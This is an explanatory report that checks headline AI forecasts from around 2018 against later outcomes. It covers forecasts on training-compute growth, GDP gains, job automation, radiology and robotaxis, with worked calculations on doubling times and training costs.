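# How headline claims about AI from around 2018 compare with what happened

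## The claims and how to check them

Between 2013 and 2020, researchers, consultancies and technology executives published figures on how fast artificial intelligence (AI)'s use of computing power was growing, how much AI would add to the world economy, and how many jobs machines could take over. Governments and newspapers repeated them for years. The figures followed the rise of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, which began to overtake older methods of recognising images in 2012. As of December 2026, several of the dates attached to the figures have passed, and there are interim data for others. Comparing the figures with what happened can also help AI forecasting more broadly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the US research organisation RAND, lists a lack of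 resolved forecasts, those whose outcome is known, among the field's weaknesses.

The computing figure comes from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which measured training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train one model. The economic output figures come from *Sizing the prize* (2017), by the accounting and consulting firm PwC, and *Notes from the AI frontier* (2018), by the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consultancy McKinsey.

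*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) estimated the share of US jobs that computers could take over. McKinsey gave a range for the whole world in December 2017, which Campus Technology summarised in *The Future of Work When Machines Take It Over* (2018). The World Economic Forum published totals of jobs lost and gained in *The Future of Jobs Report 2018* and *The Future of Jobs Report 2020*.

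*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 machine-learning researchers. The other predictions each concern a single industry. Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla, made one on stage in 2019, and Inverse's *Tesla Autonomy Day* quotes it at length. Futurism's *Artificial Drivers* reports another by Business Insider Intelligence, a market-research service. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, made a prediction about radiologists at a Toronto conference in 2016, and Data Skeptic's *Are radiologists being replaced by AI?* gives a full version of the wording.

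| Source | Date | Wording of the number | Due date | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | September 2013 | "about 47 percent of total US employment is at risk" | None fixed; "perhaps a decade or two" | Potential estimate |
| Business Insider Intelligence, in Futurism | Mid-2010s | "10 million self-driving cars will be on the road by 2020" | 2020 | Forecast |
| Grace and colleagues | Survey 2016, paper 2017 | "a 50% chance of AI outperforming humans in all tasks in 45 years" | 2061; single tasks from 2024 | Forecast, in probabilities |
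| Hinton, in Data Skeptic | 2016 | "in five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists" | 2021, or 2026 ("it might be ten years") | Forecast |
| PwC | 2017 | "could contribute up to $15.7 trillion" | 2030 | Potential estimate |
| McKinsey, in Campus Technology | December 2017 | Between "almost zero" and a third of work activities displaced | 2030 | Scenario range |
| OpenAI | May 2018 | "increasing exponentially with a 3.4-month doubling time" | None; perhaps "several more years" | Measured past trend, plus an extrapolation |
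| McKinsey Global Institute | 2018 | "additional global economic activity of around $13 trillion by 2030" | 2030 | Potential estimate |
| World Economic Forum | September 2018 | "75 million jobs may be displaced", "133 million new roles may emerge" | 2022 | Forecast, extrapolated from an employer survey |
| Musk, in Inverse | 2019 | "we will have over a million robo taxis on the road" | End of 2020 | Forecast |
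| World Economic Forum | October 2020 | "85 million jobs may be displaced", "97 million new roles may emerge" | 2025 | Forecast, extrapolated from an employer survey |

### Five kinds of claim

OpenAI estimated the operations behind a set of models from 2012 to 2017 and fitted a line through the estimates. It chose results that were fairly well known, used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough published detail to make an estimate. Because the line describes a past trend, nothing that happened after 2018 can count against it. It could be challenged by a recount of the operations, which OpenAI aimed to get right within a factor of two to three, or by a large model from those years that the selection missed.

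An extrapolation extends a pattern beyond the data, either forward in time or to a wider population, so later data can test it. OpenAI warned that past trends cannot show how long a trend will last, and claimed only that it would be a mistake to be confident that this one would end in the short term. Anyone who used the 3.4-month doubling time to estimate compute in the mid-2020s was making a much stronger claim than OpenAI had.

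A potential estimate is a figure for what could happen if stated conditions hold. On its methodology page, PwC describes its results as the potential "size of the economic prize", as opposed to direct estimates of future growth. Weak growth alone therefore does not contradict the $15.7 trillion figure. Contradicting it would take more specific evidence, such as companies adopting AI as widely as PwC assumed without producing the estimated gains.

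The clearest definition of a scenario comes from climate research. The Fourth Assessment Report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC, 2007) defines it as a coherent and plausible picture of a possible future, without any stated likelihood. McKinsey's range for displaced work activities is close to a scenario in this sense. Outcomes of 5% and 30% both fit the range, and only a result above a third would fall outside it. This makes the range very hard to refute, and it gives a planner little information beyond its upper end.

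A forecast is a statement of what someone expects to happen, ideally with a probability. The probability shows how uncertain the forecaster is, but it also makes the forecast harder to test, because no single event can refute a 50% chance. A group of such forecasts can be tested together. If researchers give each of many abilities a 50% chance of arriving by some date, about half should have arrived by then. Grace and colleagues asked about 32 such milestones, and respondents put 20 of them within ten years, or by 2026. But the milestones are not independent. One advance in deep learning can bring a dozen of them forward together, so the 32 amount to far fewer than 32 separate tests.

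The World Economic Forum's totals combine a forecast with an extrapolation. Employers said what they expected to do with their own workforces, and the Forum scaled up their answers from firms with about 15 million workers to large firms worldwide. The totals could therefore be wrong even if employers predicted their own hiring perfectly. The Forum introduced the 75 million and 133 million figures as "one set of estimates" from a range and advised caution.

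How to check the 47% figure depends on which kind of claim it is. If it is a forecast of job losses, employment statistics settle it, and a US economy that still employs most of its clerks, drivers and cashiers in 2033 would refute it. If it is an estimate of potential, meaning what machines could technically do, those statistics are nearly irrelevant, because employers may keep people in automatable jobs for reasons of cost, law or custom. Evidence against the estimate would have to show that machines still cannot perform the tasks of an occupation on the high-risk list, or that they can perform the tasks of one rated safe.

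Osborne and Frey (2018), in *Automation and the future of work*, insisted that their estimate concerned technical potential: "Our study wasn't even a prediction." Their experts had classed waiting tables as non-automatable, while their algorithm classed it as automatable, and they took the opening of a restaurant chain without waiters in 2016 as proof that the algorithm was right. One chain shows that such a restaurant can exist, which supports an estimate of technical potential, but it is weak evidence about an entire occupation. In the 2013 text, Frey and Osborne disclaimed any attempt to forecast changes in the mix of occupations. Soon afterwards in the same text, however, they described their probability scale as a rough timeline, on which high-risk occupations are "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon", which gave readers some grounds for taking the number as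 a forecast.

### Due dates and definitions

The due date is the date by which the claimed outcome was supposed to occur, and so the first date on which anyone can conclusively judge the claim. Some of the dates in the table are firm. Hinton said five years but allowed that it might take ten. OpenAI gave no date. "The Future of Employment" said "perhaps a decade or two" in 2013, which gives a window from 2023 to 2033, but Frey and Osborne have since declined to be held to it.

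A forecast date is useful only if the forecast defines what has to happen by then. Sarma and colleagues attribute much of the apparent disagreement among AI forecasters to different targets, with some predicting technical capability, some deployment in practice, and some a transformed society. The 2016 survey shows how large the effect can be. Respondents asked when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers gave an even chance within 45 years. Others, asked a logically similar question about when every occupation would be fully automatable, gave an even chance within 122 years.

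For cars, the definition may matter more than the date. Business Insider Intelligence's forecast of 10 million cars covered only "user-operated" self-driving technology, according to Futurism, so a count of driverless taxis would not test it. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room for Hinton's remark, separates the prediction that AI would take over the diagnostic task from the advice to stop training radiologists. Gans considers the prediction within Hinton's expertise, but much of what the advice depended on outside it. Hinton has since said that he was speaking only about image analysis (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*).

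### Baselines and the missing counterfactual

Every claim about AI's effect needs a baseline, which is what would have happened without AI. In climate research, the IPCC's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages* distinguishes a current baseline, which people can observe, from a future baseline, which is a projection that leaves out the factor under study. PwC uses a future baseline that combines population growth, growth in the capital stock and technological change at its average historical rate.

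Using past averages is a problem because they already include the effects of earlier inventions, such as electricity and computers. PwC concedes that it is very difficult to tell whether AI will add to the historical growth rate or only help economies maintain it as the effects of older technologies fade. In the second case, AI could contribute a great deal to GDP growth without raising it above its past average.

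Nobody can observe the baseline, or counterfactual, because the world without AI did not happen. Frey and Osborne described an experiment that would solve this problem by comparing two identical economies that do not trade with anyone, only one of which is exposed to the new technology and falling computing prices. Without that experiment, researchers have to guess at the second economy. Radiology shows the difficulty on a small scale. The number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10% in ten years, according to an economist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed. An ageing population and wider health insurance were increasing demand for care in the same years, so nobody can tell from the headcount alone whether AI lowered the number, raised it or made no difference.

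Checking claims about AI's capabilities or the number of robotaxis doesn't require estimating what would have happened without AI. To find out whether software reads scans better than radiologists do, researchers can give both the same scans. Checking claims about GDP and employment does require that estimate, and these are also the claims with the largest numbers.

### Levels and growth rates

GDP claims come in two forms that are easy to confuse: the level, which is how much larger the economy will be in a given year than it would have been without AI, and the growth rate, which is how much faster it will grow each year. PwC's news release, *AI to drive GDP gains of $15.7 trillion with productivity improvements* (2017), gives the level, with world GDP 14% higher in 2030 as a result of AI. Spread evenly over the 13 years from 2017, that is about 1 percentage point of extra growth a year.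 The McKinsey Global Institute gave both forms, about 16% for the level and 1.2% a year for growth. These are consistent, since 1.2% a year compounds to 15.4% over 12 years and 16.8% over 13.

The two firms' percentages don't seem to be comparable, because they appear to be shares of different totals. PwC's $15.7 trillion is 14% of about $112 trillion, a plausible size for the world economy of 2030 in the 2016 prices that PwC used. McKinsey's $13 trillion is 16% of about $81 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy in 2017, which fits McKinsey's wording, "compared with today". As a share of PwC's larger total, McKinsey's $13 trillion would be under 12%, leaving aside any difference in prices.

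An extra percentage point of growth a year is also hard to detect, because recessions, trade disputes and swings in commodity prices can move world growth by as much. PwC warned that such forces might amplify AI's effect or cancel it in the published figures. McKinsey also expected the gain to arrive unevenly. It assumed that adoption would follow an S-curve, starting slowly, speeding up and then levelling off, and that AI's contribution to growth by 2030 would be at least three times that of the first five years. This may well be right, since companies need time to reorganise around a new technology, but it means that disappointing data from the early 2020s is only weak evidence against the projection.

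### Doubling times and compounded error

Trends in computing usually come as a doubling time, the time in which an exponentially growing quantity doubles. A doubling time of T months corresponds to growth by a factor of

2^(12/T) a year.

A doubling time of 24 months, the figure OpenAI gave for Moore's law (the long-run trend in computer chips), means growth by a factor of 1.4 a year. A doubling time of 3.4 months means a factor of 11.5, a little above the "factor of 10 each year" that OpenAI gave as a rounded equivalent. Exactly tenfold growth would mean doubling every 3.6 months. The other headline number in the analysis, a 300,000-fold increase since 2012, is about 18.2 doublings. At 3.4 months each, these take about 62 months, or just over five years.

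Small errors in T become large ones when somebody projects the trend forward. If T1 is the assumed doubling time and T2 the true one, the projection after a given number of months is too high by a factor of

2^(months × (1/T1 − 1/T2)).

The formula is one growth curve divided by the other. A result below 1 means that the projection was too low.

Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models, those among the largest by that measure when released, has doubled every 5.2 months since 2020. Errors in the doubling time compound, so a projection based on 3.4 months would be too high by a factor of 2.3 after one year, 69 after five years and about 4,800 after ten. The two trends cover different models and different years, so this comparison illustrates the formula but is not yet a fair test of what OpenAI wrote.

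Measurement error compounds in the same way. If the last of OpenAI's points were three times too high, a line through only the first and last points would give a doubling time of 3.4 months when the true figure was 3.7. The difference hardly matters for the years up to 2018, but ten years further on it becomes an error of a factor of about eight.

### The verdicts

Five verdicts cover the possible results of a check.

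- Held: the outcome matched the claim within its stated margin or, where it had none, closely enough that a decision based on the number would have come out the same.
- Right direction but wrong rate: the quantity moved the way the claim said, but much faster or slower.
- Failed: the due date passed without the outcome, or the quantity moved the other way. An event that arrives years late still counts as a failure if the date was the substance of the claim.
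- Not yet due: the date lies after December 2026. Interim data can make such a claim look more or less likely, but they cannot settle it.
- Cannot be checked: the claim has no usable date or definition, or a test would need a counterfactual that nobody can reconstruct.

Where a claim combines two kinds, each part gets its own verdict. OpenAI's measurement for 2012 to 2017 can be correct whether or not the trend continued. An estimate of potential is judged on its conditions and technical content, even where most people who quoted it took it for a forecast.

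## Training compute: the 3.4-month doubling and the forecasts built on it

The 3.4-month doubling time that OpenAI published in 2018 is based on only 15 AI systems. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, who wrote the analysis, began with AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto that won an image-recognition contest in 2012. They ended with AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, two game-playing programs that the London company DeepMind announced in late 2017. Most of the others recognise images or speech, or translate text.

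Amodei and Hernandez gave each system's training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work a computer does in a day at 10^15 operations per second, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. A FLOP is a single addition or multiplication.

### How OpenAI counted

Where a paper described its network in enough detail, Amodei and Hernandez counted the operations. They worked out how many multiply-adds the network performs on one training example, then multiplied by the number of examples and by the number of times the training program ran through them. For AlexNet, this gives

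1.2 million images × 90 runs through the data × 0.75 billion multiply-adds × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP.

The factor of 2 counts each multiply-add as two operations. The factor of 3 covers a forward pass, in which the network produces its output, and a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the network and takes about twice as much computing. OpenAI, presumably using less rounded inputs, gives the result as 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP, or 0.0054 petaflop/s-days.

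For papers with less detail, they started from the hardware. AlexNet's creators had trained it for five to six days on two graphics cards, each with a top speed of 0.00158 petaflop/s. Training programs rarely get near the top speed, so Amodei and Hernandez assumed a third of it:

2 cards × 0.00158 petaflop/s × 5.5 days × 1/3 ≈ 0.0058 petaflop/s-days.

The two methods agree well for AlexNet and differ by at most a factor of 1.4 in the other cases where OpenAI published both results. The estimate for Google's 2016 translation system is much weaker. The hardware calculation gives about 2.5 petaflop/s-days, but for a version trained on far less data than the production version. Amodei and Hernandez estimated that the production version needed 10 to 100 times as much compute, and multiplied by the geometric mean of that range, about 32, to get 79 petaflop/s-days.

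OpenAI then fitted a line through the 15 estimates. The first version gave a doubling time of 3.5 months, which AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, quoted at the time. OpenAI later changed it to 3.4. The selection favoured systems that used a lot of compute for their time, so the line describes the projects that used the most compute, not typical ones. OpenAI separately listed several important results that used modest amounts of compute. One was the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, which took 0.089 petaflop/s-days to train, less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaGo Zero's total.

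In 2019 OpenAI extended the analysis back to 1959 by adding about ten older systems. It found that training compute had doubled roughly every two years before 2012, in line with Moore's law. The older estimates are accurate only to within an order of magnitude. They also leave out expert systems, the hand-written programs that attracted much of the AI investment of the 1980s, because those programs were not trained on data. Even so, the addendum made the 3.4-month rate look more striking, since it now seemed to break sharply with half a century of slower growth.

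OpenAI expected cost to eventually limit the number of chips, and physics to limit their efficiency. But it also saw room for the trend to continue, because the hardware for the largest training runs had cost only single-digit millions of dollars, while the world was spending about $1 trillion a year on hardware. In the 2019 addendum, OpenAI described itself as "very uncertain about the future of compute usage".

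Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, made a bolder forecast. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) quotes his testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives: "We expect this to continue for the next 5 years". He added that this would require no new hardware technology. Unlike the published analysis, his forecast covered a specific period, ending in 2023.

### What later counts found

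The trend seemed to stop almost as soon as OpenAI had described it. In 2021 Alex Lyzhov added seven newer models to OpenAI's set. The largest model of 2020, OpenAI's language model GPT-3, had needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, the largest of 2017. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) gives the implied doubling time as more than two years.

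Sevilla and colleagues collected a much larger sample of 123 notable systems from 1952 to 2022 and used OpenAI's methods to fill in missing compute figures. They found that compute doubled every 5.6 months from 2010 to 2022, with a 95% interval of 5.0 to 6.2 months. They calculated the interval by refitting the trend line to 1,000 random resamplings of the data and shifting each compute estimate by up to a factor of two in either direction.

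Sevilla and colleagues also set apart 16 unusually large models, starting with DeepMind's first AlphaGo in late 2015. The compute used to train these doubled only every 9.9 months. But they picked out the large models by eye, then chose a statistical threshold to match, and said they weren't confident in the distinction. So the 9.9-month figure deserves less weight than the six-month one.

Epoch AI updated this work in 2024 with three times as many compute estimates and recommended summarizing the growth as 4 to 5 times a year. For frontier models, meaning those among the ten largest when they came out, it found that growth slowed to 4.2 times a year around 2018, though the date of the slowdown is uncertain by more than a year in either direction. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a growth rate of 5 times a year for the largest language models since 2020, with a 90%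 interval of 4 to 6.

| Estimate | Models | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time in months (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 | 2012–2017 | 11.5× | 3.4 (none given) |
| Lyzhov | OpenAI's set plus 7 | 2018–2020 | Under 1.4× | Over 24 |
| Sevilla and colleagues, all models | 98 | 2010–2022 | 4.4× | 5.6 (5.0–6.2) |
| Sevilla and colleagues, largest models | 16 | 2015–2022 | 2.3× | 9.9 (7.7–17.1) |
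| Epoch AI, 2024 | Ten largest at any time | 2018–2024 | 4.2× | 5.8 (5.2–6.5) |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Five largest language models at any time | Since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 (4.6–6.0) |

### Why the early rate was so high

OpenAI's measurement for 2012 to 2017 seems to have been about right. When Sevilla and colleagues limited their own data to the period from AlexNet to AlphaZero, they had 31 systems, about twice as many as OpenAI, and got a doubling time of 3.7 months. However, the 95% interval runs from 2.8 to 6.2 months, which includes the slower rate that fits the whole decade. If 31 systems were too few to distinguish the two rates, OpenAI's 15 were very likely too few as well. OpenAI published no interval, and its figure of 3.4 months looked more precise than the data allowed.

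AlphaGo Zero made the problem worse. Like a sister program, AlphaGo Master, it learned largely by playing games against itself, and simulating those games took most of its compute. Epoch AI excludes both programs when it fits the frontier trend because these two alone make growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards. OpenAI's 15 systems included AlphaGo Zero, which raised the estimated growth rate, but not AlphaGo Master. Lyzhov measured later models against AlphaGo Zero, and that choice of baseline also explains much of the stall after 2018.

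Estimates of the compute used to train AlphaGo Zero differ by a factor of about 250. Carey puts it at 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which fits OpenAI's 300,000-fold increase. Epoch AI's table of notable models lists 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, probably because that figure leaves out the simulated games. Calculated from AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero alone, the doubling time is 3.3 months with the higher estimate and 5.8 months with the lower one.

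But AlphaGo Zero cannot be the whole explanation. A line from AlexNet to Google's translation system, which involved no games, gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, or 3.1 to 3.9 months across OpenAI's range of estimates for that system. Growth was fast in those years, probably because deep learning started with so little hardware. AlexNet ran on two graphics cards. Most of the systems OpenAI counted from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight, and the large ones from 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100. Starting from so few, a company that already owns thousands of chips can increase the number it uses tenfold several times before anyone has to approve a large budget.

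That stage had ended by the time of AlphaGo Zero, for which DeepMind used hardware worth up to $35 million. Epoch AI suggests, without much confidence, that growth slowed because training runs beyond about 10^22 FLOP needed dedicated clusters and better chips.

Language models later went through the same stage. They were still small in 2017, and from then until May 2024 the compute used to train notable ones grew by a factor of 9.5 a year, doubling every 3.7 months. The largest language models caught up with the rest of the field around the release of GPT-3 in 2020, and their compute then grew more slowly, by a factor of about 5 a year. This was the second time that training compute had doubled every three to four months while a new method moved from spare hardware to large budgets, and both times growth slowed once the budgets were large.

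### Extending the line to GPT-4

Projections that used the 3.4-month rate can be compared with GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in March 2023. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

The calculation needs a starting point. OpenAI's fitted line runs through the middle of the 15 systems, well below AlphaGo Zero. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a study with the same main title as OpenAI's, put the line at 20,000 petaflop/s-days on the day of GPT-3's release in May 2020. That is 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. GPT-4 followed 33.6 months later, so the line had risen to

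1.7 × 10^24 × 2^(33.6/3.4) ≈ 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP,

which is nearly 80 times Epoch AI's estimate.

Someone who started from AlphaGo Zero, the largest system on OpenAI's chart, would have had 64.9 months to cover and a result of

1.6 × 10^23 × 2^(64.9/3.4) ≈ 9 × 10^28 FLOP,

about 4,300 times the estimate. The two projections use the same growth rate and differ by a factor of 55, because AlphaGo Zero stood that far above the line. Other starting points give other answers.

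| Starting point | Training compute at the start (FLOP) | Projection for GPT-4 (FLOP) | Times too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, September 2012 | 4.7 × 10^17 | 6 × 10^28 | 2,900 |
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017, OpenAI's count | 1.6 × 10^23 | 9 × 10^28 | 4,300 |
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017, Epoch AI's count | 6.5 × 10^20 | 3.6 × 10^26 | 17 |
| Fitted line, May 2020 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 80 |
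| GPT-3, May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 2.9 × 10^26 | 14 |

The GPT-4 figure is rough. OpenAI has not published the compute, so Epoch AI based its estimate on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the training run. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its methods, rates the estimate "speculative", meaning a 90% interval of about 31 times in either direction. The true number could be as high as 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The fitted line is above even that, but the projections from GPT-3 and from the lower AlphaGo Zero count are not, so GPT-4 alone cannot rule them out.

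A forecast that started from AlphaGo Zero would have been about 44 times too high even with the right growth rate, a doubling time of 5.2 months. Epoch AI finds that growth of 4 times a year from GPT-3 leads to 1 × 10^25 FLOP, and growth of 5 times a year to 3 × 10^25, both close to the estimate. These results rely partly on hindsight, since the data behind the growth rates include GPT-4. A forecaster in mid-2020 would have found growth of 3.2 times a year among notable models and 6.9 among the largest, which would still have given a useful forecast of between 0.8 × 10^25 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP.

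### How long anyone could pay for it

In July 2018, two months after OpenAI's analysis, Carey asked how long anyone could afford the trend. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, compute grows tenfold in just under a year. The price of computing was falling too, but only tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so Carey calculated that the cost of the largest project would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. (Carey's algebra contains a slip, and the correct result is 1.05 to 1.3 years, which changes little.) The time left before the cost reaches a given ceiling is then

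log10(ceiling ÷ present cost) × years per tenfold rise.

Carey put the training cost at the time at $10 million, a rough figure for AlphaGo Zero. Spending would reach the limit for private companies, $20 billion, in 3.7 to 4.6 years. That was about what Amazon and Google each spent on research and development in a year. It would reach the limit for the US government, $200 billion, in 4.9 to 6 years. That was 1% of GDP, roughly the share that went to the Manhattan Project. If specialised chips made computing a thousand times cheaper, the trend could last about ten years in all.

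Carey's calculation held as an upper limit. The trend ended well within ten years, while spending was still far below the ceilings. Outside estimates put the training cost of GPT-3 at about $4.6 million, less than half of what Carey had assumed for AlphaGo Zero three years earlier. Carey had allowed for an earlier end, for instance if AI research was less profitable than people hoped. The calculation was sound, but a planner who used it to predict when growth would slow would have been several years late.

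Carey also doubted Brockman's forecast that the trend would continue for five more years, because private companies would run out of money before then. Brockman's forecast was wrong. Five years of doubling every 3.4 months would have multiplied training compute by about 200,000, but the compute used in the largest known training run grew by a factor of about 130 from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-4.

Carey also estimated when training runs would use as much compute as simulating a human brain for the 18 years of a childhood. By a median estimate, the simulation would take about 7 million petaflop/s-days, which training runs would reach within three and a half years, by early 2022, if the trend continued. The largest known training run came close in July 2025, at 5.8 million. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary so widely that the milestone itself means little, but the delay of three and a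 half years gives an idea of how far growth fell behind the trend.

Lohn and Musser of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, repeated the exercise in January 2022. They used the price Google charged for its AI chips, about $450 per petaflop/s-day at full speed. By the end of 2021 the trendline had reached just over a million petaflop/s-days for one training run, which would cost about $450 million at that price. If the trend continued, a single run in October 2024 would cost as large a share of the economy as a year of the Apollo programme had, and one in June 2026 would cost more than the GDP of the United States.

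Falling computing prices hardly changed this projection. If the price halved every four years, the cost of training would exceed US GDP in November 2026, and if it halved every two years, in May 2027. Lohn and Musser also calculated that, on the same trend, training one model would take every chip in every data centre for three years by December 2025. If they had underestimated the supply of chips by a factor of ten, that date would be only one year later.

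They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, and that it might have broken already. It had already broken. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, less than a fifth of the 20,000 on the trend line at that point. Lohn and Musser still described the trend as "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3. A gap of that size looks small on a logarithmic chart that spans many powers of ten.

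The gap between the trendline and the largest training runs has since grown much wider. Google's language model FLAN was the largest run of 2021 in Epoch AI's table, at 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and the trendline was about 40 times higher by the end of that year. No known model reached a million petaflop/s-days until February 2025, when Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 3, which was also the first model above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's data. The largest known run as of late 2026 is Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The trendline, extended to December 2026, reaches about 1.4 × 10^31 FLOP, nearly 30,000 times as much.

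Developers seldom publish their compute any more, so training runs larger than Grok 4's may well have taken place, and the hardware for them exists. The largest known data centre, xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI. At 30% of top speed, it could repeat Grok 4's training in about two weeks. But even a run ten times as large as Grok 4's would be about 3,000 times below the 3.4-month doubling trend.

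Epoch AI converts compute into dollars by assuming that chips run at 15% to 35% of their top speed and rent for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. On those assumptions, and with chips as fast as the H100, Grok 4 cost roughly $0.6 billion to $2.8 billion to train. The cost could be higher, because training by trial and error, which the newest models rely on heavily, uses chips less efficiently. Either way, the largest known run cost around 0.01% of US GDP, well below the $20 billion that Carey thought a private company could pay.

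Costs have still been rising quickly, by a factor of 3.5 a year according to Epoch AI. The chip supply never became the limit that Lohn and Musser calculated either. They projected that one model would need every chip in the world's data centres at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was then using 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power for all its research, training and customers combined.

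### Whether progress came to rely less on scale

Lohn and Musser also argued that, as compute growth slowed, AI progress would have to come more from better algorithms and specialised applications than from scale. They still called compute extremely important, but advised governments to attract and train researchers instead of simply trying to outspend rivals on computing power. Their prediction about the source of progress proved much less accurate than their claim about the break in the trend.

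The paper included an estimate for GPT-4, 14 months before OpenAI released it. It assumed a model 100 times the size of GPT-3 and calculated that training would take at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days and cost about $200 million. It warned that this might not be easy, because a model of that size has to be split across thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and some experts questioned whether developers could spread the work much further. Epoch AI estimates that the real GPT-4 took about 240,000 petaflop/s-days, over 60 times as much as GPT-3. From FLAN in 2021 to Grok 4 in 2025, the compute used in the largest known training run grew 250-fold.

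Growth in training compute slowed, but it was a mistake to treat it as slow. To show how much compute had mattered, Lohn and Musser noted that better algorithms had cut the computing needed to match AlexNet by a factor of 25 between 2012 and 2018, while the largest training runs grew by a factor of 300,000. At the slower rate of 5 times a year, compute still grows by a factor of more than 15,000 in six years, far more than the factor of 25 from algorithms. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that larger scale accounted for about two thirds of the improvement in language models over the previous decade.

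Garfinkel's *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* had drawn a similar conclusion from OpenAI's data much earlier. Garfinkel reasoned that if compute had been growing faster than people thought, then each unit of it had produced less progress than they thought, and the growth was less likely to last. AI progress should therefore slow "pretty soon" unless something major changed. Garfinkel was right that the growth of compute would slow, but progress sped up. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, while models without reasoning training gained about 6.

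Reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before it answers, is the best evidence in favour of Lohn and Musser. OpenAI's o1 used the same kind of base model as the earlier GPT-4o, but had this training and more time to work on each answer. It scored 77% on a test of graduate-level science questions, against 48% for GPT-4o, with a small amount of extra compute. Epoch AI concludes that a FLOP used for reasoning training probably improved performance more than one used to make the base model larger. Grok 4 did not seem markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Some people suspected that xAI lacked algorithmic improvements that the other companies had found.

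These improvements also depend on scale. Reasoning training needs a strong base model, and the largest companies find better methods by running experiments that use large amounts of compute, as Transformer also reports. Those experiments don't count towards the training compute of a finished model. In 2018 OpenAI chose the compute used to train a single model as the measure most likely to track how powerful the best models are. Now that companies put so much compute into experiments and into running models for longer on each question, that measure leaves out more of the compute they use to improve models. The conclusion that progress would rely less on scale was wrong for the years right after 2022. Since late 2024 it has looked better for single training runs, but not for the industry's total compute.

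## Efficiency, electricity and carbon

Every estimate of how much electricity, money or carbon AI uses depends on one identity:

total resource use = amount of computing × resources used per unit of computing.

The amount of computing is in turn the number of results people want multiplied by the computing each result takes. Training compute, which grew about fivefold a year in the 2020s, is part of that amount. Most well-known figures on efficiency, carbon and electricity came from measuring one of these factors and making assumptions about the others, and those assumptions usually caused the errors.

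### Less computing for the same result

Danny Hernandez, who had co-written OpenAI's analysis of training compute, next measured how much less computing a fixed result needed as methods improved. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, which OpenAI publicised as *AI and Efficiency*, took AlexNet's accuracy as the standard. AlexNet had the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the test images. For each later network, they counted the training needed to do as well:

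operations per image × images per pass through the data × passes needed.

EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet and half as many operations per pass, so it needed 44 times less computing overall. The computing needed therefore halved about every 16 months over seven years. Moore's law alone would have given an 11-fold gain in that time.

AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. Counting only those passes would have cut the gain from 44-fold to 30-fold and lengthened the halving time by only a month or two. The choice of task affects the halving time more. In machine translation, Hernandez and Brown found a 61-fold gain in three years, which means the compute needed halved every six months. They said it was unclear how far any of these rates applied to other tasks.

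The 16-month figure for image recognition has held up reasonably well. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimates a halving time of about nine months, but its 95% interval of 3.6 to 25.4 months includes 16. The estimate also counts some improvements in the software that runs on the chips, which the earlier method may have missed.

Estimates for language models are higher and harder to interpret. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites earlier work that attributed a gain of more than 10,000-fold in ten years to algorithms, which implies a halving time of nine months or less. In the paper's own experiments, most innovations gave small gains that were about the same at every scale. Together, these gains came to less than tenfold and made up roughly 10% of the total improvement at 2023 compute levels. The paper identifies two changes whose benefit grows with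 scale. One was the switch to the Transformer from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. The other was a better rule for dividing a compute budget between model size and training data.

The rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on how much compute a developer has and which old method serves as the reference. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports a similar pattern from tests on a small model. Advances that depend on large amounts of compute had no effect on the model or made it slightly worse, while the others helped at every scale tested.

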